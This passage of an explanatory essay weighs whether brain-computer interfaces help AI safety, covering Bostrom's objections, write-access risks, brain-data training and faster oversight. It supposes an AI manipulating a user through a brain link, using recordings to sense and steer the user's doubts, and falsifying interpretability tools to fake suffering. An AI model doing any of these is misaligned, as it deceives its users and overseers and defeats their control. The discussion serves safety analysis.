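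The obvious precaution is to let the AI write very little, and only to one small part of the brain. niplav doubts this would be enough, because the brain isn't divided into sealed compartments, and a tighter limit would also make the link less useful. Angle unintentionally gives another reason for doubt. He hopes engineers will find areas of the brain where a small amount of data can produce a rich and convincing experience. This would be wonderful for a blind person, but it would also make a low data limit poor protection, because a few well-placed bits might make a bad idea feel right.

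Today's devices are nowhere near this. They produce spots of light and sensations of touch, or adjust circuits involved in movement and mood, and no general-purpose AI chooses the pulses. But the conclusions of Musk's tertiary layer are meant to feel like the user's own, and the ability to produce that feeling would also make manipulation possible.

An AI couldn't use a read-only device to influence the brain directly, but it could still use the recordings to learn about its user's psychology faster than it could from conversation. It might detect a slight doubt before the person noticed it, and change the subject. The person would keep their ordinary defences against manipulation, but the AI would get much better feedback on what worked.

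Even someone who only watches the AI is not completely safe, and a closer look at it may not be enough to keep them in control. Researchers are developing tools that display what happens inside an AI model. niplav imagines an AI that understands these tools well enough to change what they show, perhaps so that it seems to be suffering because people have confined it. This could happen with or without a brain interface.

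### What Bostrom's objections cover

People who doubt the merger often cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) considers several ways something far more intelligent than people might arise. *SRG 4*, an online reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, gives three reasons he thought brain interfaces were unlikely to produce such an intelligence: the interfaces carry serious health risks, they have to compete with eyes and ears that already work very well, and the brain probably has other bottlenecks.

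On the first point, Bostrom mentioned infection and bleeding. He also cited a study in which people with deep brain stimulators for Parkinson's disease did worse than a comparison group on tests of verbal fluency, attention and memory. Safer devices could weaken this objection.

Bostrom's other two points would still hold if surgery improved. The eye already sends the brain millions of bits a second, so another connection would add little unless the brain could make sense of more. Engineers would have to upgrade nearly all of the brain to make that possible. They would in effect have built an artificial mind, which they could just as well run on a computer without surgery. Bostrom also doubted that people could download ideas from one another, because each brain represents concepts in its own way.

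This is a strong case against premise 3, and it came a decade before Zheng and Meister's estimate. But Bostrom was asking whether an interface could make a person superintelligent. As niplav points out, the chapter doesn't cover whether a person could use one to control a superintelligence that someone else had built. His objections also don't rule out using brain recordings to train an AI.

Other writers have assumed that the merger works and asked how much of the person would remain. The AI researcher Hugo de Garis argued that a computer could become so much more powerful than a brain that the human part would hardly count. The inventor Ray Kurzweil favours connecting brains to computers, but he too expected this to keep people level with AI for only a couple of extra decades. That time could be valuable if people used it to make AI safe, but it would not be a permanent solution. Contributing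 a millionth of the thinking would not by itself give a person reason to expect a say in the result.

### Where brain interfaces could still help

Despite the case against merging, brain interfaces may still be useful for AI safety. Some more modest uses avoid the main problems with merging, though each depends on something nobody has yet established.

The most ambitious goal is to help safety researchers think better. An interface would have to improve thought and not just communication, and the measurements give little reason to expect that soon. It would also have to help safety researchers more than it helped everyone else working on AI.

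Suppose researchers need ten more years to make very powerful AI safe, but companies will build it in six. If both groups get an implant that doubles their speed, the times become five years and three, and the dangerous AI still comes first. If only the safety researchers get it, they finish a year ahead. niplav thinks a company with a strong lead and a real concern for safety might be able to limit the implant to safety researchers. The company would have to refuse to sell it to most people who wanted it.

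Efforts to speed up human thought also look too slow to keep pace with AI. If healthy people had to wait ten years for an interface that doubled their reading speed, and AI output doubled every year in the meantime, the AI team would be writing about 1,000 times as much when the interface arrived. The user could then read 0.0005% of it. A long slowdown in AI development could change this, but the slowdown would then contribute more to keeping humans in control than the interface would.

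Using brain data to train AI has better prospects. The limit of 10 bits per second applies only to what people deliberately express. Researchers could also collect headset recordings now, while people can still correct the AI models they are training.

This approach works only if the recordings add something that ordinary questions and ratings miss. niplav doubts that the brain stores a person's deepest values separately from their habits and plans. Jiang warns that a computer may detect a preference the person would not stand by. A volunteer might briefly envy a friend's success and not want any AI to act on that feeling. Researchers would have to ask people which of their reactions they endorse, which would use up some of the time the recordings save. Even perfect data would only describe what people value, and developers would still need a training method that made an AI care about it.

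Faster oversight could help with an AI that is already mostly trustworthy. If the AI honestly picks out the passages that most need a human opinion, someone who reads twice as fast can check twice as many of them. An interface might also let that person follow the AI's reasoning as it happens and spot mistakes early. Catching such an AI's mistakes is very different from restraining a hostile AI.

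Most of this is possible with a screen, and niplav thinks other research would probably do more good for the same effort. One example is interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model, which could improve human oversight without surgery. After collecting the arguments, niplav raised the estimated value of brain-interface research for AI safety by about half, but still didn't consider it a leading approach.

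The remaining proposal is to develop the safer kinds of neurotechnology first. Funders and regulators could favour devices that only read brain activity and that people can take off, and hold back those that would let an AI write to the brain. They would need to know in advance which kinds were safer and be able to advance those without also advancing the riskier ones much, and neither is certain. The ultrasound that Merge Labs is developing, for example, might eventually both read and write.

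A ban on write access would also hurt patients, since deep brain stimulators and cochlear implants depend on it. A narrower rule could allow those treatments but forbid companies from letting a general-purpose AI choose the stimulation. The slow progress of brain interfaces helps here, because hardly anyone has a device the rule would cover and no company yet depends on selling one.
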